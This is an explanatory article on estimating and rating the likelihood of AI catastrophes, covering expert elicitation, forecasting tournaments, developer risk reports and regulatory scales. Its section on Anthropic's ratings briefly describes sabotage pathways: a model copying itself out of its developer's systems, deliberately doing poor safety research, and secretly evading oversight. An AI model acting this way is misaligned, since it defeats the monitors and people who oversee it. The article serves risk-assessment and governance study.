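Jackson and colleagues' September 2026 paper draws on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Several of the paper's authors also worked on the cyberattack models. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to use "state of the art" methods to model serious risks, but the paper says there is no agreement on what those methods are.

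Researchers have not settled how to combine different kinds of data, how much detail a model needs, whether to use several models of the same risk, or how much of the full range of risks a set of scenarios covers. That coverage affects any estimate of total risk. Murray and colleagues often had to narrow a scenario to make it possible to estimate, and they would need many more than nine scenarios to cover cyber risk as a whole.

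It is also unclear who should build the models, who should check them and how much developers should disclose. Jackson and colleagues argue for independent evaluation and for institutions that keep the models up to date. They want modellers to track their assumptions, because a calculation based on what attackers could do last year may be wrong after the next AI release.

Testing the models is another unsolved problem. If a model predicts ten times as much damage from ransomware, researchers can compare that prediction with the following year's losses. They cannot test an estimate of once in 200 years for the running example this way, because the chance of a year without a disaster is 99.5% if the estimate is right and 87% if the true rate is once in 7.4 years. Researchers can check some of the steps sooner, for example by counting attempted attacks or measuring how much an AI system helps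 people with a task, but the chance that a working weapon kills 1,000 people is much harder to check.

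## Expert estimates and the effect of how the question is asked

Some inputs to a risk calculation, such as the chance that a working weapon kills 1,000 people, cannot be estimated from data because there are none. Assessors estimate these using expert elicitation, a structured procedure for collecting and combining experts' numerical judgements. For AI catastrophes, the results depend heavily on which experts take part and how the question is worded.

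### Cooke's method and IDEA

Hanea, Burgman and colleagues warn in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that some elicitation methods can work substantially better than others. Two established methods, Cooke's method and IDEA, differ in how they decide which experts to trust.

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. An analyst writes the questions, usually ten or more, from the experts' field. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. For a panel on AI and cybercrime, one question might be how many ransomware attacks police recorded in a particular month. For each question, an expert gives three numbers. The true answer should have a 5% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 95% chance of being below the third.

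The analyst then counts where the true answers fall. With 20 questions, an expert who judges their own uncertainty well should have about one true answer below the lowest number, nine between the lowest and the middle, nine between the middle and the highest, and one above the highest. A statistical test converts how closely the expert's counts match these into a calibration score between 0 and 1. An expert with counts of 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores about 0.62, while one with counts of 5, 5, 5 and 5 scores about 0.0001, because ranges that should have contained the true answer 90% of the time did so only half the time.

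A second score rewards narrow ranges, since an expert could otherwise score well by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight, and can give a weight of zero to anyone whose calibration is too poor. The analyst then uses these weights to combine the experts' answers to the real questions.

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert first studies the question alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate. A facilitator then shows the group everyone's answers without names. The experts discuss their evidence and what they think the question means, and each gives a second estimate in private. The facilitator combines these second estimates, usually with a simple average. Murray and colleagues used IDEA to get inputs for their models of AI-enabled cyberattacks.

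Suppose five experts estimate the chance that the running example, an AI disaster that kills at least 1,000 people, happens in the next ten years. Their first answers are 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 40%, with a mean of 10.2%. They then discuss their answers and discover that the fifth expert was including deaths in war. That expert changes their answer to 4%, which lowers the mean to 3%. The first mean is equivalent to once in 93 years (band 2 of the example scale) and the second to once in 330 years (band 1). The median, or middle answer, is 3% both times, so choosing between the mean and the median can matter as much as the discussion.

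Neither Cooke's method nor IDEA solves the problem of catastrophes that have never happened. Cooke's test questions need known answers, so they cannot be about AI disasters, and 20 questions are too few to show whether an expert can tell a risk of one in 1,000 from one in 100,000. IDEA can clear up misunderstandings, but agreement after a discussion doesn't show that the group is right.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

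The best-known estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where the median was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. According to Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar, participants made forecasts and debated them in four stages. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained.

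The organisers had expected the debate to bring experts and superforecasters closer together. Participants wrote more than five million words, but *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, 2023) reports that they disagreed about AI extinction nearly as much at the end as at the beginning.

The choice of participants may explain part of the gap. According to the tournament's report, as quoted by a reader of that article, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, and many people in that movement worry about AI. People who already consider AI dangerous may also be more likely to become experts on its dangers.

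A later study by Josh Rosenberg and colleagues at the institute examined the disagreement about AI by bringing together 22 people, some sceptical about the danger and some concerned. According to Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, the sceptics put the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 0.1% and the concerned group put it at 25%, a 250-fold difference. Weeks of discussion brought the estimates only slightly closer, to 0.12% and 20%. Lohn thinks such disagreements may come partly from imprecise terms, since people can confuse how likely a catastrophe is with how strong the evidence for it is. Lohn proposes measures called Belief and Plausibility to keep the two separate.

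If the rate is constant until 2100, the sceptics' 0.1% is equivalent to about one catastrophe in 77,000 years, and the concerned group's 25% to about one in 270 years. The example scale puts both in band 1. An estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 would have to be above 54% to reach band 2.

The tournament also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that people who did this well gave lower estimates of the risk of extinction from all causes by 2100. Among superforecasters, the fifth who predicted others' forecasts most accurately estimated 0.4%, and the least accurate fifth estimated 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. People with low estimates may have understood the other side's arguments better. Their own estimates may also have been nearer the middle of the group. People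 often assume that others think as they do, so someone near the middle will predict the group well without understanding anybody's arguments.

### The 2026 Delphi study

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked about a much shorter period and got higher estimates. They surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the panel's answers and reasons, and can revise their own answers in later rounds. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. Each expert rated only the kinds of risk they knew about, so each of the 24 kinds had between 34 and 163 raters.

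MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has published the question, in which experts estimated how likely each level of harm is "to occur from [Risk Name] over the next 5 years". They divided 100 points among five levels: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. "Catastrophic" covers more than a million deaths, but also financial losses above $100 billion and outcomes such as the global collapse of democracy. If a risk could cause several types of harm, experts were to use the most severe.

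In a scenario where organisations and governments take no further measures against AI risks, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest estimates were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. In a second scenario, with practical, cost-effective measures, both estimates fell to 12%, five risks stayed above 10%, and none fell below 5%.

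| Chance over five years | Chance in one year | Equivalent frequency | Example scale | UK government scale | WSPS scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (18 risks are at or above this) | 2.1% | Once in 47 years | Band 2 | Second-highest band | "Rare" |
| 12.8% (false information) | 2.7% | Once in 37 years | Band 2 | Second-highest band | "Rare" |
| 21.5% (dangerous capabilities) | 4.7% | Once in 21 years | Band 2 | Second-highest band | "Rare" |

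On the example scale, these rates are about two to five times the upper limit of the lowest band. On the UK government's scale, the chances are about 50 to 110 times the upper limit of the lowest band, which puts them in the same band as "disease X". But a company using the Canadian WSPS scale would rate all these catastrophes "Rare", because that scale's lowest band goes up to 5% a year.

The conversion treats each answer as the chance of a separate event, but experts may have been thinking of harm that builds up gradually. Environmental damage from data centres, for example, could exceed $100 billion without any single disaster. The answers also cannot be used directly for the running example, because a disaster that kills 1,000 people is only "severe" on the study's scale, and an outcome can be "catastrophic" without killing anybody.

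Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 18 figures into a chance that at least one catastrophe happens. If each risk had a 10% chance and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But the categories overlap. For example, an AI-designed biological weapon could fall under each of the two highest-rated risks. If all the risks overlapped completely, the combined chance would be 21.5%, the highest single figure.

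The answers may be too high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the panel consisted of AI risk specialists, who may be more worried than other experts and have no record of accurate forecasting. Saeri and colleagues also report averages, which a few high answers can raise. If nine experts say 2% and one says 82%, the average is 10% but the median is 2%.

The response format may also affect the estimates. Psychologists have found that people tend to spread probability evenly over the options they are given, and with five options an even split gives 20% to "catastrophic". The panel did not simply split the probability evenly, since that would give an average severity of 3, and the five highest-rated risks averaged between 3.44 and 3.49. But a single point out of 100 is already 1%, so an expert who thinks the chance of a "catastrophic" outcome is one in 10,000 has to use a fraction of a point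 or round down to zero.

Estimates from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were far lower, at 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but they were for an AI catastrophe that kills about 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues consider their results broadly consistent with those from forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". A tenfold difference still affects the rating, because 1% over five years is about once in 500 years, which is in band 1.

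### Percentages and "1 in X"

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 members of the public alongside its tournament. According to Forecasting Research Institute and Williams, they were college graduates, largely from the UK and the US. When they answered in percentages, their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first read ten examples of probabilities. These included 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning during one's life, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. They then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". Their median estimates were 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The AI estimate is 600,000 times lower than the 2% from the first survey.

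The follow-up changed both the answer format and the examples, so its results don't separate their effects. Percentages may push answers up, because someone who thinks an event is possible but extremely unlikely might write 1%. The examples may push answers down. The two median estimates were only slightly lower than the probability in the example of a newborn becoming president, possibly because people compared extinction with the rarest events they had just read about.

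Neither answer is obviously correct. A 1 in 15 million chance of extinction from all causes by 2100 equals a rate of about one extinction every 1.2 billion years. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, so the lower answer is hard to believe even for natural causes alone. This doesn't support the 5% answer, which depends mostly on new technologies, for which there is no comparable record.

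The experiment tested only members of the public. Experts and superforecasters might be less influenced by the format, since many had already thought about these risks and superforecasters have more practice with probabilities. But even a much smaller effect would matter. If the change of format lowered experts' answers by a factor of 100, their 3% would become 0.03%, less than a tenth of the superforecasters' 0.38%.

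The Forecasting Research Institute and Morris describe a similar instability, in which people usually ignore very small probabilities but give them too much weight when asked about them directly. The institute planned to test whether skilled forecasters can judge tiny probabilities accurately in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true answer. It also planned to ask whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning. A reader suggested letting people first choose a range, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down.

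### When the lowest step is "rare"

On the example scale, both of the public's answers about AI are in band 1, although the percentage answer is equivalent to once in 3,800 years and the "1 in X" answer to once in 2.3 billion years. An organisation that used the scale to rate both surveys might conclude that the public's view was stable.

The difference matters a great deal for decisions. With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction by 2100 means about two million expected deaths a year, while a 1 in 30 million chance means three or four.

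The steps of a scale can also influence the estimates people make with it. If the lowest step is "less than once in 100 years", assessors may treat once in 100 years as typical of a very rare event, as the survey's participants may have done with the newborn president. Adding steps for once in 1,000, 10,000 or a million years would let assessors record smaller risks, but it might also lead them to choose lower rates for the same event. An organisation could check for such effects by asking some assessors for a percentage and others for a "1 in X" chance. If the two groups' answers differ by a factor of 1,000, neither set deserves much confidence.

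### Whether short-term accuracy carries over

One way to choose between the experts and the superforecasters would be to compare their accuracy on questions that have since been answered. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* does this for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known outcomes by 2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than the public. The median of all participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's.

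Both groups underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Experts had given this a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Across four measures of AI progress, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6% and superforecasters 9.7%.

This is a reason to trust the superforecasters less on how fast AI will advance. It is a weaker reason to distrust their estimates of extinction risk, because someone can expect powerful AI soon and still think that people will keep control of it. The institute also found correlations close to zero between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks.

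A simple rule that always predicts no change did at least as well as individual forecasters on the 38 questions. For a catastrophe that has never happened, this rule gives a probability of zero, and it would keep a perfect score until the first disaster. A good record on short-term questions can therefore come partly from a habit of predicting no change, which does not help with unprecedented events.

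The two sides in the tournament often agreed on what would happen by 2030 but disagreed strongly about extinction, so the 2030 outcomes could not show which side was right about extinction. *Improving judgments of existential risk* makes the related point that forecasting possible precursors helps only if they lead towards the catastrophe.

Some evidence suggests that experts can forecast with skill over longer periods. *Long range subjective probability* examines forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Expertise can thus help with some rare, slow developments. But the nuclear specialists could learn from countries that had already acquired weapons, whereas specialists forecasting an AI catastrophe have no earlier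 cases to learn from.

### Language models as simulated experts

Few people know both AI and a field such as biological weapons, so some researchers ask language models for estimates instead. Models can answer thousands of questions cheaply, and they forecast well in some settings. In July 2025, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) concluded that the best models were approaching the level of superforecasters, although flaws in early studies, such as testing models on events whose outcomes were already in their training data, had cast doubt on such results. Models have since matched professional forecasters on questions whose answers become known within a few months.

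Those questions have the same limits as the tournament's short-term ones, and some techniques that improve forecasts on them make estimates for rare catastrophes worse. According to *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say*, the practice that most distinguished the best of the winning bots in an autumn 2025 contest was limiting how close their probabilities could get to 0 or 100%. This is sensible when a single overconfident mistake can ruin a score. But a bot that never goes below 1% will give any catastrophe at least a 1% chance of happening in the next year, even if its true frequency is once in ten million years. A 1% annual chance is equivalent to about once in 100 years, the boundary between bands 1 and 2.

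The most direct evidence on AI risk comes from Murray and colleagues' ransomware estimates, where a panel simulated by a language model gave very different answers from the human experts. Nobody knows which answers were closer to the truth.

A simulated panel also contains less information than its size suggests. If an assessor asks one model to play 50 experts, all 50 answers come from the same training data, and any error in what the model learned about biology or cybercrime will affect them all. Averaging the answers reduces random variation but not the shared error. The training data may also include the published estimates from the tournament and similar studies. If the model then puts the chance of extinction from AI at 3%, it may be repeating the human experts' figure, so the assessor should not count it as an independent estimate.

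## How AI developers and governments rate the likelihood of catastrophe

Experts disagree greatly about the chance of an AI catastrophe, but developers and governments still have to rate it. AI companies mostly describe the likelihood in words or judge what their models can do instead. European and Californian rules allow both approaches, while the British government uses percentages in its risk register.

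### Anthropic's ratings

In February 2026, Anthropic published a report on four ways its models could contribute to a catastrophe. The report focused on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model.

| Threat | Overall rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by the model itself | "Very low but not negligible" | Anthropic does not believe the model has dangerous goals or could hide them well |
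| Automated research and development | "Very low" | The model cannot yet do all the work |
| Known chemical or biological weapons | "Very low but not negligible" | Filters and other safeguards |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" | The model's limited abilities |

Anthropic gives no probability or time period for ratings such as "very low", either in its summary of the ratings or in its conclusion on each threat. "Very low" could mean one in 100 or one in a million, over a month or over the whole time the model is in use. The order of the ratings is also unclear, since "very low but not negligible" could be a higher rating than "very low" or the same rating worded more cautiously.

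The wording goes back to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which rated the risk from earlier models "very low, but not fully negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains the rating by quoting Anthropic's statement that the models do not pose a "significant risk" of contributing to later catastrophes, but "significant" is not given a number either. Anthropic's August 2026 report has a section of definitions, but the terms Mowshowitz discusses from it, such as "pervasive" and "severe", describe kinds of misalignment and are not risk ratings.

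A vague rating can also stay the same when the risk changes. Anthropic rated the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model than Opus 4.6, "very low, but higher than for previous models". A risk register that recorded only "very low" would not show the increase. Anthropic did not change the word until the risk had risen further, when it raised its misalignment rating to "low" in August.

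The February report's figures for likelihood are relative. Anthropic prioritizes kinds of sabotage that could greatly increase the likelihood of a global catastrophe, for example by 50%. It does not give the starting likelihood, so a 50% increase could mean a rise from 1% to 1.5% or from 20% to 30%.

Anthropic also uses "frequency" in an unusual sense, to mean how often the model would have to misbehave for each of eight pathways from sabotage to catastrophe to succeed. Deliberately doing poor safety research is "high frequency" because the model would have to do it repeatedly. Copying itself out of Anthropic's systems is "low frequency" because a few actions could be enough. Anyone who mistook these labels for likelihood bands could wrongly conclude that a "low frequency" pathway is less of a concern, when it gives monitors fewer chances to notice.

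### Multiplying words

In August, Anthropic decomposed the risk from misalignment into three factors. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic multiplies the chance that a type of misalignment exists, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. It rates these factors in words rather than numbers. For serious misalignment that widely affects a model's behaviour and has gone unnoticed, it rates the chance as "very low" and the share that safeguards would miss as "somewhat low".

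Readers can't multiply those two phrases without first assigning a probability to each. If they mean 1% and 30%, the product is 0.3%. If they mean 0.01% and 10%, it is 0.001%, which is 300 times smaller.

Anthropic also combines several weaker judgements into a stronger one. According to the section headings of its August report, the "very unlikely" rating for this type of misalignment rests on four claims: two that it is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely". Four independent arguments can justify more confidence than any one of them, but these are not fully independent and could all fail together. Several depend on the assumption that the models are poor at secretly evading oversight, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic accepts that many of its claims would fail if this were wrong.

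### Why the least familiar threat got the highest rating

A lack of past cases does not always lead to a low rating. In its February table, Anthropic rated novel weapons, by which it means weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19, higher than known chemical and biological weapons. Nobody has ever used such a novel weapon, while terrorists have used known ones, though rarely and with limited casualties.

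Anthropic did so without expecting such an attack. A well-resourced group would have to try to design the weapon, succeed, and then use it or release it by accident. Anthropic considered each step plausible but the whole sequence "highly unlikely".

Other considerations supported a higher rating. Anthropic had not yet worked out in detail what kinds of help from AI would matter most. Its strongest filters did not cover every relevant use, and extending them could obstruct useful medical research. Opus 4.6 scored 0.603 on a test of creative biological engineering, compared with 0.14 for people with PhDs. However, experts who questioned the model found that it sped up their research but did not consistently produce original ideas.

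These are also ratings of risk, which depends on damage as well as likelihood. A one in 10,000 chance of 100 million deaths means 10,000 expected deaths, while a one in 1,000 chance of 100,000 deaths means 100. Anthropic could therefore have thought an attack with novel weapons was less likely than one with known weapons and still rated its risk higher.

Anthropic gave its lowest rating to a second unprecedented threat, automated research. It fears that AI could speed up research enough to upset the global balance of power, or that people could lose control of the systems doing the research. It had no agreed figure for the likelihood, and rated the risk "very low" because Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR objects that AI could speed up research substantially before it automates all of it. Together, the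 two ratings suggest that Anthropic does not rate a threat lower or higher simply because it is unfamiliar.

When choosing which threats to assess, Anthropic gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless it has specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern. A threat with no history could therefore be left out before anyone rates it, although Anthropic did assess novel weapons.

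A rating without a number is also hard to correct. Anthropic's rating for known weapons relied heavily on filters that block dangerous requests and answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters were off for contractor chats from May 2025 to April 2026, including when Anthropic published the February rating. The effect on the risk may have been small, since few contractors are likely to be planning an attack. But readers can't work out how much the rating should change without knowing what probability it stood for.

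### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer applies stronger safeguards to a model. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels. A model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability if it could create unprecedented ones. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with High capability needs safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development.

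The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company runs tests meant to give a warning before a model reaches one of these levels. The framework does not require the company to estimate how likely a catastrophe is in a given year.

Testing a model's abilities avoids the main problem with frequency scales, because developers can do it before anyone has been hurt and do not need a record of disasters. They can also treat missing evidence as a reason for caution. In July 2025, OpenAI applied its High safeguards for biology to ChatGPT Agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

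Anthropic did something similar with Claude Opus 4. In one trial, participants had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25%, while those who could also use Claude without its safeguards scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. This was below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 times, but the 63% had a margin of error of 13 points, so the true ratio could have been anywhere from about 2 to 3. Anthropic could no longer rule out the need for stronger protections, so it applied them.

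A threshold does not show how likely a disaster is, because that also depends on how many people try to cause one. Suppose a model gives each serious attacker a 5% chance of building a working weapon, and each weapon has a 2% chance of killing at least 1,000 people. With one attempt a year, an attack that deadly would happen on average once in 1,000 years, which is band 1 of the example scale. Fifty attempts a year would raise that to once in 20 years, which is band 2, even though the model's abilities are the same. A threshold also does not show how often the safeguards will fail, which matters most once a model has crossed it.

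It can also be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 on one test of AI research would rule out the ability of an entry-level researcher, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. Anthropic still concluded, mainly from its staff survey, that the model was not at that level, but described the situation as a "gray zone". Anthropic also revised two thresholds, for automated AI research and novel weapons, before its August report. Mowshowitz now expects developers to find a way around a threshold if a model crosses it but seems harmless, and to be careful with a model that seems dangerous even if it hasn't crossed one.

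### "Very low" and "more than 10%"

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes the estimate, which was his own, not the company's. He was also one of two internal reviewers of the 2025 pilot report, which rated the risk from Anthropic's models at the time as very low.

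The two statements cover different systems. GDN Online reports that Hubinger considered the risk from existing models "low" and was worried about future AI that might improve itself. The 10% figure also covers AI from every developer. Anthropic gives an industry-wide rating, but on the assumption that all developers have models and practices like its own. Its ratings also leave out the possibility that its progress helps less careful competitors move faster, which the company discusses separately.

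The time horizon also matters. At a constant rate, a 10% chance over ten years is equivalent to once in 95 years, which is just inside band 2. Anthropic expects to publish a new report every three to six months, so each report mainly has to cover the models in use until the next one.

| Period and assumption | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Ten years | 10% |
| The first six months, if the hazard is constant | 0.5% |
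| The first six months, if the hazard doubles every year | 0.005% |

If the hazard doubles every year, it stays in band 1 for the first seven years. A company that rates it every six months could publish the lowest rating 14 times in a row, even though the chance of extinction over the decade is 10%.

A shorter horizon explains less of the gap for sabotage, because Anthropic's rating includes catastrophes that happen after the reporting period if they result from something a current model does during it.

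The type of outcome makes the gap harder to explain, because extinction is only one of the catastrophes that Anthropic considers. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance must therefore give catastrophe at least a 10% chance for the same systems and period.

Differences in scope and time could therefore explain the whole gap, mainly because the most dangerous systems may not exist yet, but nobody can check whether this is the actual explanation. If "very low" means less than one in 1,000 over six months, it fits the rising hazard in the table, but it fits the constant hazard only if current models account for less than a fifth of the total. Mowshowitz would like future reports to forecast the risk from later models, which would make the comparison easier.

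### Probability under European law

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) found no official method for calculating this risk in the European Commission's original impact assessment or its later guidelines. Companies often have to assess their own systems, and they have a reason to prefer a low result because riskier systems carry more obligations.

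The first difficulty is deciding what the probability refers to. A 40% chance of rain could mean that it rains on 40% of days like this one, or that it will rain for about 40% of the day, in which case some rain is almost certain. Similarly, the chance that one conversation with an AI system causes harm is much smaller than the chance that at least one conversation does during a year.

Gasiola and colleagues cite the use of AI to create a biological weapon as a case where the probability is especially hard to measure. They note that someone who relies only on observed frequencies might assign a probability of zero to an event that has never happened, which would make the risk zero too, however severe the harm. A company could even benefit from collecting less data, because it would have fewer chances to observe harm. They call this kind of convenient choice "risk hacking".

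Frequency methods can give a figure above zero even for an event that has never happened. The rule of three uses only observed frequencies, but it gives an upper limit on the probability, which is higher when there are fewer observations. If regulators asked for this limit, a company that collected less data would have to report a higher figure. Gasiola and colleagues recommend that regulators ask for estimates under several interpretations of probability.

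The word "combination" is also ambiguous. If an assessor multiplies probability by severity, an extreme harm with a tiny probability can be rated as a minimal risk. An assessor can instead consider one first and examine the other only if the first is high enough. The order matters for the running example, an AI disaster that kills at least 1,000 people. If the assessor expects such a disaster once in 200 years and starts by excluding anything rarer than once in 100 years, the disaster is excluded before anyone considers the deaths. Starting with severity keeps it in the assessment and gives the assessor a reason to spend time on the probability.

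Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implicitly takes a severity-first approach. For example, it bans police from using real-time biometric identification in public places, with some exceptions, without first requiring an estimate of how probable the harm is. But it lets companies remove some systems from the high-risk category if those systems pose no significant risk, so a low probability of harm can still matter later.

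Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can follow a separate, voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Developers that follow it agree to estimate both the probability and the severity of serious risks, but may express the result in numbers or words. The code's examples include a risk score of "moderate" and a probability of "unlikely". They also agree to set their limits for acceptable risk in terms of model capabilities, as the companies' own frameworks already do.

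### California, the United States and Britain

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of the most advanced models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. The law sets no minimum probability, and a danger can be foreseeable even if it has never happened. Large developers must publish how they assess these risks, and their assessments can use capability thresholds.

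In its February ratings, Anthropic reserves "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's existence or to the stability of global systems. It deals with California's legal definition in separate documents. A disaster that killed 1,000 people would be far above California's threshold but might not count as catastrophic in Anthropic's report. The report's "very low" rating is therefore not a suitable likelihood for the running example in a risk register.

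A 2022 US law called for a study of global catastrophic risks, which the research organisation RAND published in 2024. The study also gave no number for the risk from AI. RAND could use geological evidence to estimate how often large asteroid impacts and volcanic supereruptions happen, but it had no such record for AI. It described the AI risk in words, partly as something that could worsen other dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war. AI systems have become much more capable since then, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

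Likelihoods in the British government's national risk register are percentages. The register uses a five-year period for accidents and a two-year period for attacks. If the running example has a rate of once in 200 years, an accident of this kind has a 2.5% chance of happening in five years, which puts it in the middle of the register's five bands. An attack with the same rate has a chance of just under 1% in two years, which puts it in the second-lowest band. Both would be in the lowest band on the example scale.

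| Rule or register | What assessors have to provide | Would "very low" be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A combination of probability and severity, with no set method | Probably |
| EU code of practice | Estimates of probability and severity, in numbers or words | Yes, with a suitable method behind it |
| California's SB 53 | An account of how the developer assesses "foreseeable and material" risks | Yes, with that account |
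| UK national register | A percentage band over two or five years | No |

The British government gives percentages only to the risks it decides to score. In the 2023 edition of its risk register, it discussed AI as a "chronic" risk, meaning a long-term challenge rather than a single emergency, and gave it no likelihood band. In 2025 it published a separate analysis of chronic risks. An AI disaster that kills 1,000 people would be a single emergency, so it could have its own entry and percentage even if the government still treats AI in general as a chronic risk.

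## Scales designed for events without a record

Researchers have proposed several ways to rate risks that have no record, and an organisation can also require a review of the worst catastrophes whatever their likelihood. To compare these designs, suppose that the running example, an AI disaster that kills at least 1,000 people, happens once in 200 years on average. This falls in band 1 of the example scale, as does an event that happens once in ten million years.

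### Likelihood levels that differ by a factor of ten

Wisakanto and colleagues divide likelihood into nine levels, numbered 0 to 8, each covering a range of probabilities over a stated period. Level 8 covers probabilities of 1 in 10 or more, and level 7 runs from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. Each level below that is ten times less likely, down to level 1, which runs from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million. Level 0 is for the "provably impossible", such as a perpetual motion machine, so an event does not belong there merely because nobody has seen it.

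There are also six severity levels. Level 1 starts at one death, level 3 at 700, level 4 at 40,000 and level 6, "globally catastrophic", at 500 million. A table converts each pair of likelihood and severity levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. The four disasters below, which all scored 5 on an ordinary five-by-five matrix, get four different ratings here.

| Event | Expected frequency | Chance in five years | Likelihood level | Severity level | Risk level |
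|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster that kills a million people | Once in 200 years | 2.5% | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Disaster that kills a million people | Once in 10 million years | 1 in 2 million | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Disaster that kills 1,000 people | Once in 200 years | 2.5% | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| Disaster that kills 1,000 people | Once in 10 million years | 1 in 2 million | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The table gives severity a lot of weight. A globally catastrophic harm has a risk level of 6 even at likelihood level 1, while a marginal harm that is almost certain has a risk level of only 4. Expected deaths support this order. A 1 in 100 million chance of 500 million deaths equals five expected deaths, while an accident that is certain to kill one person equals one.

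Large differences in likelihood can therefore matter less than differences in severity. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 AI risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030. Those risks would get an 8, because a million deaths and $100 billion in damage are both in severity level 4. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's highest estimate for 2030 was only 0.35%, but it would also get an 8 because it was for a catastrophe that kills about 800 million people.

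Shortening the assessment period still lowers an event's rating. Over one year instead of five, the running example has a 0.5% chance, which reduces its likelihood level to 6 and its risk level to 5. Splitting an event into scenarios also still lowers its rating, because the summary shows the highest risk level among the scenarios instead of adding them up. If an assessor divides the running example into ten equally likely pathways, each has a risk level of 5, and so does the summary.

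The scale also has a gap between level 1, which stops at 1 in 100 million, and level 0, which starts at 1 in a trillion. A probability of one in a billion, the figure that the 1975 Reactor Safety Study gave its worst accident, fits neither level. For a disaster that kills ten million people, rounding up to level 1 gives a risk level of 4, and rounding down to level 0 gives 0. Extending level 1 to cover everything that is not provably impossible would close the gap. Little would be lost, since the chance of a mistake in the argument for such a low probability is usually much larger than one in a billion.

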